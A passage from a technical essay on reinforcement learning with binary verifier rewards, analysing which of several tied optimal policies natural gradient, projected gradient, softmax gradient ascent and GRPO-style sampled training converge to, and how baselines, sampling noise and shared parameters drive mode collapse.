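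The two limits look similar in the example because the base model already succeeds half the time. If it succeeded 1% of the time, the projected gradient would spread 99% of the final probability evenly over the accepted outputs, however the base model weighted them. Nobody could train a language model this way, since each step would have to add probability to every accepted text, including texts the model would never write. The rule is a useful comparison because it optimises the same J as the others but can reach a quite different optimum.

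### Softmax gradient ascent favours the leader

A softmax policy computes its probabilities from scores: π(y) is proportional to e^θ(y). Softmax gradient ascent measures a step by straight-line distance in the scores, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - J\big)$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse this rule in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. It differs from natural gradient by the factor π(y). Raising the score of an output that the model almost never writes hardly changes J, so its gradient component is small. At the start of the example, the accepted scores rise at rates of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.09, with the fastest rise for y₂, the most likely accepted output.

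Subtracting the equations for two accepted outputs i and j gives the rate at which their log-ratio changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (\pi_i - \pi_j)(1 - J)$$

The most probable correct output increases its lead over the others. However, the factor 1 − J shrinks as training succeeds, so the lead might level off at some finite ratio. The final policy could still be diverse if the total of 1 − J over all future time is finite, but if the total is infinite, the probability of the leading output approaches 1.

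To find out, let q be the split among accepted outputs, as before, and ρ the corresponding split among rejected ones. Under gradient ascent J rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, which works out as

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = J^2(1-J)^2\Big(\sum_{\text{accepted}} q(y)^2 + \sum_{\text{rejected}} \rho(y)^2\Big)$$

Each sum is at most 1, so dJ/dt is at most 2(1 − J)². This means that 1/(1 − J) grows by at most 2 per unit of time, and therefore

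$$1 - J(t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\frac{1}{1-J_0} + 2t}$$

The failure rate can't fall faster than a constant times 1/t, and the integral of 1/t is infinite. (It doesn't fall much more slowly either. The sum of q² is at least 1/m, so 1/(1 − J) grows by at least J₀²/m per unit of time.)

The most likely accepted output, i, always holds at least a share 1/m of the success rate, and the ratio of its probability to that of any other accepted output j never shrinks. If i starts strictly ahead, π_i − π_j therefore stays above some positive constant. The log-ratio grows at least as fast as that constant times 1 − J, and because 1 − J falls no faster than a multiple of 1/t, the log-ratio grows without limit. Softmax gradient ascent therefore converges to a point mass on the accepted output that was most likely at the start, which is y₂ in the example. The same happens with finite steps of any constant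 size, because each step still increases the log-ratio and 1 − J still falls no faster than a multiple of 1/t. If several accepted outputs tie exactly for the lead at the start, they stay tied and split the probability equally in the limit.

### How slowly the concentration happens

The point mass is a statement about infinite time, and most of the practical interest lies in what happens before. The path of the split has a simple exact form. Take the reciprocals of the starting shares, subtract the same number σ from all of them, take reciprocals again, and rescale the results to sum to 1:

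$$q_i \;\propto\; z_i = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{q_i(0)} - \sigma}$$

As training proceeds, σ rises from 0 towards the smallest of the reciprocals, which in the example are 5, 2.27 and 2.78. Subtracting σ = 1.6 from each leaves 3.4, 0.67 and 1.18. Inverting these differences and scaling them to sum to 1 gives a split of 0.112, 0.565 and 0.323.

With n equally likely rejected outputs, the success rate at that point follows from

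$$\frac{J}{1-J} = \frac{J_0}{1-J_0}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\prod_i \frac{z_i}{q_i(0)}\Big)^{1/n}$$

For n = 2 and σ = 1.6 the right-hand side is 9.0, so this is the split at a success rate of 90%. The table gives the split among y₁, y₂ and y₃ under all three rules.

| Success rate | Natural gradient | Projected gradient | Softmax gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 |
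| 90% | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.259, 0.393, 0.348 | 0.112, 0.565, 0.323 |
| 99% | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.266, 0.387, 0.347 | 0.039, 0.789, 0.172 |
| 99.9% | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.267, 0.387, 0.347 | 0.010, 0.939, 0.051 |
| Limit | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0.267, 0.387, 0.347 | 0, 1, 0 |

Softmax gradient ascent takes about 15 units of time to reach 90%, about 100 to reach 99%, and nearly 800 to reach 99.9%. Natural gradient ascent reaches the same levels in 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 units.

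How visible this concentration is during training depends heavily on the size of the starting lead. If the base model's split were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the limit would again be a point mass on the leader. But at 99% success the split would have moved only to about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, so an observer would probably conclude that training preserves diversity.

The rejected outputs affect how far the split among accepted outputs has moved along its path at a given success rate, but not the path itself. With a single rejected output of probability 0.50 in place of two of 0.25, the split at 90% success is 0.14, 0.51 and 0.35. If the same 0.50 is spread over a vast number of very unlikely rejected outputs, the split at 90% is 0.04, 0.79 and 0.17. The gradient lowers each rejected output's score in proportion to its probability, so the scores of very unlikely outputs barely fall. The policy then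 has to reach 90% by raising the accepted scores, which widens the gaps between them. A language model's failures are also spread over many unlikely outputs, which suggests more concentration at a given success rate than in the small example. But its correct solutions are spread out too, and it has no separate score for each output, so these figures shouldn't be applied to it.

### Scores for tokens instead of whole outputs

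The tabular case can also score tokens, as a language model does, with a separate score for each possible next token after each possible beginning. This does not change the result for natural gradient. Each token's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its advantage, which is the change in the probability of eventual success when the model writes that token. That probability is J before the first token and R(y) after the last, so the advantages along an output y add up to R(y) − J, as before.

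Generating outputs token by token can change which optimum softmax gradient ascent reaches. Suppose one accepted output begins with "Let" and has probability 0.30, two accepted outputs begin with "First" and have probability 0.25 each, and a rejected output begins with "Maybe" and has probability 0.20.

- With one score per output, the output that begins with "Let" is the likeliest, and the limit is a point mass on it.
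- With one score per token, "First" leads "Let" by 0.50 to 0.30 and takes all the probability. After "First" every continuation passes, so no gradient acts there, and the limit gives the two outputs one half each.

Natural gradient ascent reaches (0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125) in both cases, but the optimum that softmax gradient ascent reaches depends on what the scores are attached to. The claim that softmax gradient ascent ends at the most likely accepted output holds only for a table with one score per whole output.

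### Stopping time as a selector

The stopping time determines the success rate under both natural gradient and softmax gradient ascent, but it affects the split among correct answers only under softmax gradient ascent. If softmax training stops at 99% success, y₂ makes up 79% of the policy's correct answers. Training about eight times as long raises that share to 94%, while the success rate rises by less than one percentage point.

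The stopping time t is the sum of the step sizes, so it depends on the learning rate schedule. If the step sizes shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, t never exceeds that sum, however many updates the run makes. Sampling also slows training, because at a 99% success rate all the samples pass in about 92% of GRPO's groups of eight, and those groups produce no update.

Earlier training can also affect which optimum the policy reaches. To escape a bad starting point, Mei and colleagues suggest training with an entropy bonus for a while and then switching it off. They designed this to speed up training on problems with one best action. When several actions tie for best, the bonus also pulls the split between them towards uniform. Plain softmax gradient ascent then starts from nearly equal shares, where the log-ratios hardly move, so the split can stay close to uniform for a very long time.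 This can't be predicted from the final stage's objective alone, which contains no bonus.

### Rescaling the gradient

For a single prompt, a given update rule reaches the same optimum whether the objective is J, log J or GRPO's arcsin √J. The gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J. In GRPO with a very large group, the rewards have mean J and standard deviation √(J(1 − J)), so normalisation divides the gradient by √(J(1 − J)). In both cases, a single positive factor multiplies the rate of change of every score, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed.

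The table above therefore also describes log J and large-group GRPO, provided that the steps are small and clipping has no effect. At a success rate of 99%, the softmax split is 0.039, 0.789 and 0.172 for all of them. As J approaches 1, GRPO's factor grows, so its failure rate falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t. Concentration also happens faster, because the success rate determines the split on a fixed path.

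The same reasoning applies to normalised gradient ascent, which divides the gradient by its length. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that softmax, natural and normalised gradient ascent all reach a global optimum when the gradients are exact, but at different rates. That summary omits which optimum each method reaches when optimal actions tie. Normalised gradient ascent follows the softmax path in the limit of small steps, while natural gradient ascent follows a different path and reaches a different optimum.

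With many prompts the argument fails, because each prompt's factor depends on its own success rate. For example, if one prompt has J = 0.5 and another has J = 0.01, plain gradient ascent on the average of J multiplies both gradients by the same number. GRPO multiplies them by 2 and about 10, which gives the hard prompt about five times as much weight relative to the easy one, and log J gives it fifty times as much. If the prompts share parameters, the update is the sum of these weighted gradients, so changing the weights changes the update's direction and the model follows a different path.

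The choice would have some effect even if every prompt had its own separate scores. Each prompt would follow its usual path at its own speed, so stopping them all at the same time would leave them at different points. The standard deviation that Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO therefore does not affect which optimum exact training reaches with a single prompt, but it can when there are two or more.

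### What the convergence theorems cover

Convergence theorems for policy gradients mostly concern value, meaning expected reward. With binary rewards, the expected reward J is the success rate, so such a theorem guarantees that J approaches 1. It does not determine the final policy when several actions are optimal.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first global guarantee for softmax gradient ascent. It proves that the value converges to the optimum but gives no rate. For natural gradient, it shows that the shortfall in value is at most a constant divided by the number of iterations, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of actions. The introduction refers to "the optimal policy (which is deterministic)". An optimal policy must be deterministic if the best action is unique, but it need not be when several outputs are accepted.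 Softmax gradient ascent still converges to a deterministic optimal policy in that case, but showing this requires a separate proof.

Mei and colleagues add the convergence rate, 1/t. Their main argument assumes one best action and requires its probability to stay above a positive lower bound throughout training. When several actions tie for best, most of them have no such bound. In the example, y₁ and y₃ are both optimal, but their probabilities go to zero. Mei and colleagues therefore track the summed probability of all optimal actions, which is J. This is enough to prove a theorem about value, but it doesn't show how the probability is split among the optimal actions.

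Their lower bound, which implies that the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/t, is proportional to the square of the gap in reward between the best action and the next best. When two actions share the top reward, this gap is zero, and the bound implies only that the shortfall is at least zero. That is why the derivation above started directly from the gradient.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) leave the same gap in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. They prove that value converges to the optimum under both the direct parametrization (the projected gradient rule) and the softmax one, with or without ties. Under the direct parametrization, they show that value reaches the optimum in finite time, as it did in the example at t = 0.42. Their 1/t rate for softmax, however, explicitly assumes that the optimal policy is unique. The bound divides by the difference between the best action and its closest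 competitor, which is zero when there is a tie. This is a limitation of the proof method. For one prompt with a binary reward, the two-sided bound on 1 − J above gives the 1/t rate with any number of ties.

An experiment by Mei and colleagues shows how slowly a small difference in reward can redirect the policy. They use three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, softmax gradient ascent is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When they swap the first two probabilities, the policy first moves towards the action worth 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The second action now starts out more probable than the first, and the factor π(y) amplifies this advantage until the 0.1 difference in reward reverses it. If both actions earned 1, no reward difference would counteract the advantage, and the policy would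 stay with the second action permanently.

### Published results on the policy itself

Fewer theorems concern the policy itself. The broadest covers policy mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes natural gradient and projected gradient. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, note that most earlier work on this family proves only that the value converges. They prove that the policy also converges to a single optimal policy, at any constant step size and with any number of tied actions.

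Methods in this family converge in different ways. Projected gradient stops after finitely many steps. In the five-output example with a step size of 0.1, it takes five steps, well within the general bound of 164. Natural gradient only approaches its limit, where every tied action keeps some probability. Plain softmax gradient ascent isn't in the family, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Unlike natural gradient, it drives the probabilities of all but the leading tied actions to zero.

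The theorem guarantees that a limit exists without saying which optimum it is. For one prompt with a binary reward, though, the update formula in the same paper is enough to work it out. Each member of the family has a function ψ that defines its measure of distance, and each step adds the same amount to the slope ψ′(π(y)) of every accepted output. Differences in slope among accepted outputs therefore never change:

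- For natural gradient the slope is log π(y), so differences of logarithms stay fixed. Those are the ratios.
- For projected gradient the slope is π(y) itself, so the plain differences stay fixed.
- One of the Tsallis entropies that Li and Wei cover (with parameter 1/2) has slope −1/√π(y). Keeping its differences fixed takes the example to about (0.163, 0.479, 0.358), a fourth optimum, a little more concentrated than the filtered model.

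Since ψ can vary continuously, so can the limit, and the three rules with their three end points are only examples from a continuum. Practitioners usually choose among these rules for speed or convenience.

Some other published results favour the most spread-out optimum, but with qualifications. Müller and Cayci review earlier work in which mirror descent converges to the maximum-entropy optimal policy because of a gradually vanishing entropy bonus. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) presents a bound for an actor-critic method (one that learns value estimates alongside the policy) as a bias towards high entropy, but Müller and Cayci point out that the bound doesn't identify the limit. Their own theorem does identify it for natural gradient in continuous time, and there the limit has maximum entropy only if the starting policy is uniform. From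 any other start, such as a lopsided base model, the limit is the optimum nearest to that start and is also lopsided.

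## How sampling noise and baselines choose among optima

In practice, each training step estimates the gradient from K sampled outputs per prompt, and by chance some accepted outputs appear in each group more often than their probabilities predict. Under exact softmax gradient ascent, two accepted outputs that start with equal probability stay equal, but a single sampled group that contains one more often than the other is enough to make their probabilities differ. The baseline determines how large these random changes are and whether they stop once the model produces only accepted outputs.

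### From sampling to collapse in four steps

Lochab and colleagues argue that GRPO's sampled updates concentrate the policy on a few accepted outputs through a cycle:

1. Likelier outputs appear more often. An output with probability π(y) appears Kπ(y) times in an average group. With K = 16, the base model in the five-output example produces y₁ 1.6 times, y₂ 3.5 times and y₃ 2.9 times.
2. More appearances mean a larger push. All accepted outputs in a group have the same advantage A⁺, so the total push on an output is A⁺ times its count. Its expected contribution to the gradient is therefore A⁺Kπ(y)∇log π(y) (Theorem 4.2).
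3. The ratio between two accepted outputs grows. With learning rate η, Theorem 4.3 gives the expected change as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\Big] = \eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

4. Rare outputs drop out. An output whose probability is far below 1/K is missing from most groups, and a missing output gets no direct push (Corollary 4.1).

The chance that an output appears at least once in a group is 1 − (1 − π(y))^K. For K = 16:

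| Probability of the output | Chance of appearing in a group | Average wait, in groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |

Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, although a softmax policy never gives an output zero probability, so a lost output can still be sampled and gain probability. But training runs are short. Their language-model runs make two passes over 10,000 problems with eight outputs per problem each time, so the model writes only 16 outputs per problem. A strategy with a 1% probability on some problem has an 85% chance of never appearing there. With so few samples, the cycle can hardly complete on a single problem, so any strong concentration in a language model has to build up across problems, through the parameters they share.

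They also claim in their proof that an output missing from a group always loses probability, which isn't quite right. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the missing output's score doesn't change, and its probability depends on what happens to the others. Suppose a group of two contains y₂ and y₄, with advantages +1 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The rejected y₄ starts with more probability than y₂ and loses slightly more than y₂ gains, so the probability of the missing y₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.10007. Its share of the probability on accepted outputs still falls, from 0.200 to 0.191.

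### How much of the cycle depends on noise

For a single prompt, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as the exact gradient. The amplification and the growing ratio are therefore the same drift towards the leader that occurs under exact softmax gradient ascent. Sampling noise also drives the probabilities of equally likely outputs apart and can eliminate rare outputs by chance.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) instead concludes that GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged on average, which makes the policy vulnerable to "stochastic drift from mini-batch sampling". The two papers disagree because they model the update differently. Equal advantages preserve ratios under natural gradient, whereas softmax gradient ascent multiplies each advantage by π(y) and so favours the solution that is already more probable. If the update does preserve ratios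 on average, sampling noise alone determines which of the accepted outputs the policy comes to favour.

Theorem 4.3 also needs a correction. Lochab and colleagues treat A⁺ as a constant and conclude that the drift grows as the gap widens. But in large groups, A⁺ equals √((1 − J)/J), which falls to zero as the success rate J approaches 1. The table shows y₂ and y₃ along the exact softmax path.

| Success rate | Gap π(y₂) − π(y₃) | A⁺ | Drift (gap × A⁺) |
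|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.218 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| 99% | 0.611 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 99.9% | 0.887 | 0.03 | 0.028 |

The drift first grows and then shrinks, and it shrinks faster in small groups. With K = 16 and a success rate of 99.9%, 98% of groups contain no failure and produce no update, and the average drift is about an eighth of the large-group value.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds a drift that fades as failure becomes less likely, because its equations for GRPO-style training include the probability of failure as a factor in the expected change in each correct answer's probability. The same equations predict that probability concentrates among the correct answers but spreads more evenly across the wrong ones, because the most likely wrong answers lose score fastest.

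For a fixed split, the large-group drift is proportional to √(J(1 − J)) and peaks at a success rate of one half. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise describes GRPO and similar algorithms as focusing on prompts with intermediate success rates. Collapse can still occur as the drift fades, because the total drift under the exact gradient grows without limit.

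Theorem 4.3 also describes the log-ratio as a submartingale (a process whose expected change is never negative), assuming only that y₁ starts ahead of y₂. But the expected change is positive only while y₁ stays ahead, and noise can reverse the order. In the five-output example with K = 16, the leader y₂ appears on average 0.64 more times per group than y₃, but the standard deviation of that difference is 2.5, and y₃ appears more often in about a third of groups.

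Whether the early leader keeps its lead depends on the learning rate. For a given total amount of training, smaller steps leave the drift unchanged and average out more of the noise. Suppose each update averages over its group, the success rate stays at 0.5, and y₁ has no effect. Then y₃ has about a 20% chance of overtaking y₂ for good at a learning rate of 1, and less than a 1% chance at 0.1. The exact-gradient prediction that the output that starts out most likely wins is therefore reliable only when the steps are small or the starting lead is large.

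### The controlled experiment

Lochab and colleagues tested the cycle in an environment small enough to observe the whole policy. The policy has a separate softmax score for each of 20 tokens, three of which are correct, and chooses one token. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting splits, with five random seeds per split.

| Starting split of the correct tokens | Runs won by each token | Final entropy of the split, relative to uniform |
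|---|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 5, 0, 0 | about 16% |
| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 5, 0, 0 | about 32% |
| 1/3 each | 3, 1, 1 | collapsed in every run |

An entropy of 16% corresponds to a leading share of about 0.96, and 32% to about 0.9. The success rate stayed high throughout.

The uniform runs are the most informative, because exact gradient ascent would have left the three tokens tied. Only sampling noise can explain why one of them won. This counts against *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which claims that collapse is not an artifact of finite samples or optimisation noise. The paper's theorem assumes noiseless gradient flow, which can't break such a tie.

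The skewed runs don't show whether noise or drift determined the winner, since both could produce the same one. Lochab and colleagues attribute the winner in the uniform runs to the first batch, but any early batch can reverse a small lead. Five runs are also too few to estimate each token's chance of winning, although by symmetry it should be one third.

In the same environment, an entropy bonus on the whole policy kept the three correct tokens balanced, but larger bonuses put more probability on wrong tokens. The paper's own method, which penalises only an uneven split among correct tokens, kept the split close to uniform and the success rate close to 1.

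### The comparison with a Pólya urn

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn. In the classical version, the urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. A colour drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again, much as outputs sampled in training become more likely to be sampled again.

However, the classical urn doesn't end with a single colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that, with two colours and one starting ball of each, the proportion of red balls settles at a random limit, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One colour ends above 90% in a fifth of cases, and the chance that the limit is exactly 0 or 1 is zero. With three colours and one starting ball of each, the chance that any colour ends above 90% is only 3%.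 Lochab and colleagues are right that one colour can dominate, but the classical urn is a poor model of the collapse, which occurred in all their runs.

One colour takes over completely if the reinforcement is strong enough. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour with n balls is proportional to W(n). *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states that if the sum of 1/W(n) over all n is finite, only one colour comes up infinitely often. The sum is finite for W(n) = n² but infinite for the classical urn, where W(n) = n. Pemantle describes an economic model of this kind, in which buyers favour the more popular of two technologies more than proportionally. One technology ends up with the whole market, and early chance events determine which. Softmax training similarly gives extra reinforcement to the leading output as long as some outputs still fail.

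One colour can also take over without any extra pull. In another urn that Pemantle covers, the number of balls added varies over time. Let δₙ be the number added at step n, divided by the number already in the urn. One colour takes over with certainty exactly when the sum of δₙ² is infinite. In the classical urn, δₙ shrinks like 1/n, so the sum is finite. If every step adds 1% of the current contents, the sum is infinite and one colour takes over, even though each draw leaves the expected proportion unchanged. Training with a constant learning rate resembles this 1% urn more than the classical one, because the steps don't shrink over time.

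Large early steps make lopsided limits common even when the sum is finite. If the two-colour urn adds ten balls per draw instead of one, the chance that one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls rises from 20% to 81%.

### How a baseline changes the outcome

Training a softmax policy updates scores instead of ball counts, so the urn results don't carry over directly. In the simplest case, the policy has two outputs, both accepted, and produces the first with probability p. The success rate is 1 for every p, so the exact gradient is zero.

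Without a baseline, a training step with one sample still moves the policy, because the sampled output has reward 1. If the first output appears, the log-ratio log(p/(1 − p)) rises by 2η(1 − p). If the second appears, it falls by 2ηp. The average change is

$$p\cdot 2\eta(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot 2\eta p = 0$$

and the variance is 4η²p(1 − p). The log-ratio makes a fair random walk.

Once the policy is optimal, using the group mean as the baseline makes every advantage zero, so the policy stays at the optimum it has reached. Without a baseline, the expected gradient is the same, but sampling noise moves the policy along the set of optimal policies.

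The wandering policy doesn't settle at a point mass. Suppose p is 0.999 and η is 0.1. If the first output appears n times in a row, the probability of the second falls to about 1/(1000 + 0.2n). These probabilities sum to infinity as n grows, so the second output is certain to appear again. If it appears while p is 0.999, p drops only to 0.9988. By a standard theorem on fair walks with bounded steps, the log-ratio eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The swings become extremely slow when p is near 0 or 1, so a training run of ordinary length could easily look like permanent collapse.

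The baseline also matters before the policy is perfect. Suppose J is 0.99 and two accepted outputs split the success rate 60 to 40. The drift towards the leader is the same with or without a baseline. If the policy barely changes, the accumulated drift exceeds the typical size of the accumulated noise after about 120 single-sample steps with a baseline equal to J, and after about 240,000 steps without a baseline. The baseline can therefore determine whether the initial leader wins or the output favoured by sampling noise does.

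GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the output being scored. Before division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size, without changing its direction.

### The theory of premature commitment

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, argue that baselines do more than reduce noise, the role textbooks give them. In their analysis of bandit problems, where each decision stands alone, the curvature of the objective and the noise of the gradient don't fully explain how the policy learns. Each update also affects which actions the policy samples next, so the policy can commit to an action before it has tried the others enough.

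*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* develops this idea with a quantity called the committal rate. If the policy samples the same action at every step and the total probability of all other actions falls like 1/t^α, that action's committal rate is α. When α is above 1, the sum of this probability over all steps is finite, so the policy may never sample another action. The paper proves that a policy can be guaranteed to reach a global optimum only if suboptimal actions have a small committal rate.

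Softmax gradient ascent without a baseline has a committal rate of 1, as in the two-output example. Natural gradient commits much faster. Its update divides by the sampled output's probability, adding η(R − b)/π(y) to that output's score, where R is the reward and b the baseline. In the two-output case with p = 0.999, η = 0.1 and no baseline, each further appearance of the first output cuts the second's probability by about 10%. If only the first output keeps appearing, the second's probabilities over all future samples add up to about 0.01, so it has roughly a 99% chance of never appearing again.

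A baseline makes these jumps smaller. Suppose the success rate is 0.99 and an accepted output with probability 1% is sampled. With η = 0.1 and no baseline, natural gradient adds 10 to the output's score and raises its probability to 99.6%. With b = J, it adds 0.1 and the probability rises to 1.1%. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural gradient with this value baseline converges to a globally optimal policy, with error shrinking like 1/t. The variance of the estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the paper attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

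Like the theorems for exact gradients, these results do not determine which of the tied optima the policy reaches. The committal-rate condition restricts only commitment to suboptimal actions, so it does not restrict commitment to accepted outputs, which are all optimal. The theorem on committal rates also assumes that every reward is above zero, which excludes a verifier that gives 0 to rejected outputs. With such a verifier and no baseline, sampling a rejected output does not change the policy. The policy can then commit early only to accepted outputs, which reduces diversity but not reward.

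### A separate baseline for each output

In the LessWrong post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) attribute mode collapse to repeated reinforcement, since many policy-gradient methods can keep strengthening an action each time it earns the same reward, with no limit on the total. They propose a different advantage, the "action-conditioned TD error" (ACTDE), which compares the reward with the model's current estimate for that action.

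A simplified tabular version shows the effect. It keeps an estimate Q(y) for each output, starting at zero. Each time y appears, the update adds η(R − Q(y)) to its score, then moves Q(y) a fraction α of the way towards R. The score of every accepted output eventually rises by a total of η/α, though popular outputs get this increase sooner than rare ones. The final policy multiplies the base probability of every accepted output by e^(η/α) and rescales, which is the optimum under a KL penalty with β = α/η. With η/α = 5, the five-output example ends at a success rate of 99.3% and keeps its original split among accepted outputs.

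This baseline depends on the output being scored, so it changes the average update as well as the noise. The authors accept that the method doesn't train an optimal policy. Einhorn tried it on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, where PPO collapsed onto a single action and ACTDE learned mixed strategies. The authors still describe the results outside the tabular case as mixed and convergence as unclear.

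The starting policy also affects which optimum the simplified rule reaches. The rule reaches the optimum under an entropy bonus if it starts from a uniform policy, and the optimum under a KL penalty if it starts from a pretrained model. One commenter in the discussion makes a similar distinction, accepting an equivalence in the tabular case from a uniform start but calling the extension to neural networks a "maybe" and noting that a pretrained model isn't uniform.

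For outputs with equal rewards, an ordinary value baseline already stops reinforcement once the success rate reaches 1. ACTDE would make a difference earlier, while failures still occur and the leading output keeps gaining probability.

### Groups in which every output passes

At a success rate of J, the chance that all K outputs pass is J^K. For K = 16, this is 19% when J is 90% and 85% when J is 99%. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) notes that groups with no correct output are common early in training and that all-correct groups become more frequent as the policy improves.

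*DAPO* discards all-correct groups because they produce no update. The lack of an update also keeps the policy from drifting between accepted outputs, so the split of probability among them doesn't change. A method that extracts a training signal from these groups allows that drift and may also favor some accepted outputs over others.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct outputs even when the whole group is correct, and scales the reward by the model's uncertainty at each token. It reports higher average accuracy than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 base models. In the two-output example, rewarding whichever output appears brings back the random walk. Uncertainty is the same whichever output the policy draws, so scaling by it changes the step size but favours neither output on average. *EchoRL* instead trains on selected segments of successful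 outputs as additional examples. This also reinforces solutions that happened to appear, and the selection rule may favour some of them.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature on prompts that have stopped giving a signal. A higher temperature flattens the distribution from which the model samples, so rare solutions appear more often, as do the failures that GRPO needs for an update. For example, if there is only one other possible output, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases an output's probability from 1% to about 4.5%.

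In all-correct groups an entropy bonus determines the whole update, as Lochab and colleagues point out, so nothing offsets its push towards wrong outputs.

*DSDR* (2026) adds a diversity bonus λd only to the rewards of correct outputs, where d is an output's diversity score and λ sets the strength of the bonus, and then computes the group advantage as usual. When every output in a group is correct, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a small λ gives the same advantages as a large one. For example, if one of eight correct outputs has a higher diversity score than the other seven, which all have the same score, its advantage is +2.65 and theirs is −0.38, the same as if it were the only correct output in the group.

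## What shared parameters and limited model classes change

The calculations so far gave every output, or every token after every possible prefix, its own adjustable score. A language model instead computes the scores for all prompts and texts from the same weights. An update that reinforces one accepted output therefore also changes the scores of others, and the model may be unable to represent some optimal policies. Either effect can change which optimum training reaches, even with exact gradients.

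### Outputs that share a beginning

Suppose an output has two tokens, first A or B, then 1 or 2. The verifier accepts A1, A2 and B1 and rejects B2, and all four outputs start with probability 0.25. One training step samples A1 and makes a single update with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline.

| Output | Before | After, with one score per output | After, with one score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
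| A1 (accepted) | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| A2 (accepted) | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.249 |
| B1 (accepted) | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| B2 (rejected) | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.238 |

With one score per token, the update raises the score of A as a first token. A2 also begins with A, so it loses almost no probability. B1's probability falls as much as that of the rejected B2, because both begin with B.

Exact softmax gradient ascent also ends at a different distribution, as it did with the outputs that began with "Let" and "First". With one score per output, the three accepted outputs start with equal probability and finish at one third each. With one score per token, A always leads to acceptance but B initially does so only half the time, so the gradient raises A's probability. At a success rate of 99%, A1 and A2 have 45% each and B1 has 9%, and in the limit B1's probability goes to zero. B1 is as correct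 as the other two and started out as likely, but it shares its first token with a rejected output. Natural gradient still gives one third each.

### Prompts that share weights

Prompts affect each other in the same way. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure the effect with the inner product of two prompts' success-rate gradients:

$$\kappa(x,x') = \langle \nabla J(x),\, \nabla J(x')\rangle$$

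A small step of size η that raises success on prompt x changes success on prompt x′ by about ηκ. If κ is negative, the step lowers success on x′, which is called negative interference.

Shared parameters can also change a prompt's split between correct methods without lowering any success rate. Even when all of a prompt's outputs pass and it contributes no gradient, updates from other prompts can keep changing this split. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable score that sets the probability p of using algebra rather than geometry on every prompt. Prompt 1 accepts both methods, and prompt 2 accepts only algebra. All outputs for prompt 1 pass at every p, so it contributes no gradient. But when training raises success on prompt 2 to 99%, algebra's share on prompt 1 also rises to 99%. Since κ is zero between these two prompts, a test for interference based on success rates would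 miss the change.

A third prompt that accepts only geometry would interfere negatively with prompt 2. The average success rate on prompts 2 and 3 would be one half at every p, so J would be tied again, this time among policies that all fail half the time on those two prompts.

Barakat and colleagues use κ to explain why training for pass@k can lower the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is accepted, which for one prompt is 1 − (1 − J)^k. Its gradient is the gradient of J times k(1 − J)^(k−1), so on any single prompt the two gradients point in the same direction. This factor shrinks as J rises, from 6.3 at J = 0.05 to about 10^(−8) at J = 0.9 when k = 10. If the hard prompts interfere negatively with the rest, the weighted sum of gradients can point in a direction that lowers average success.

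Pass@k can break a tie that comes from a limited model. On prompts 2 and 3 together, pass@2 peaks at 0.75 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.5 at p = 0 or p = 1, so the even mixture is the unique best policy. On a single prompt, pass@k doesn't break the tie among policies with J = 1, because they all have a pass@k of 1.

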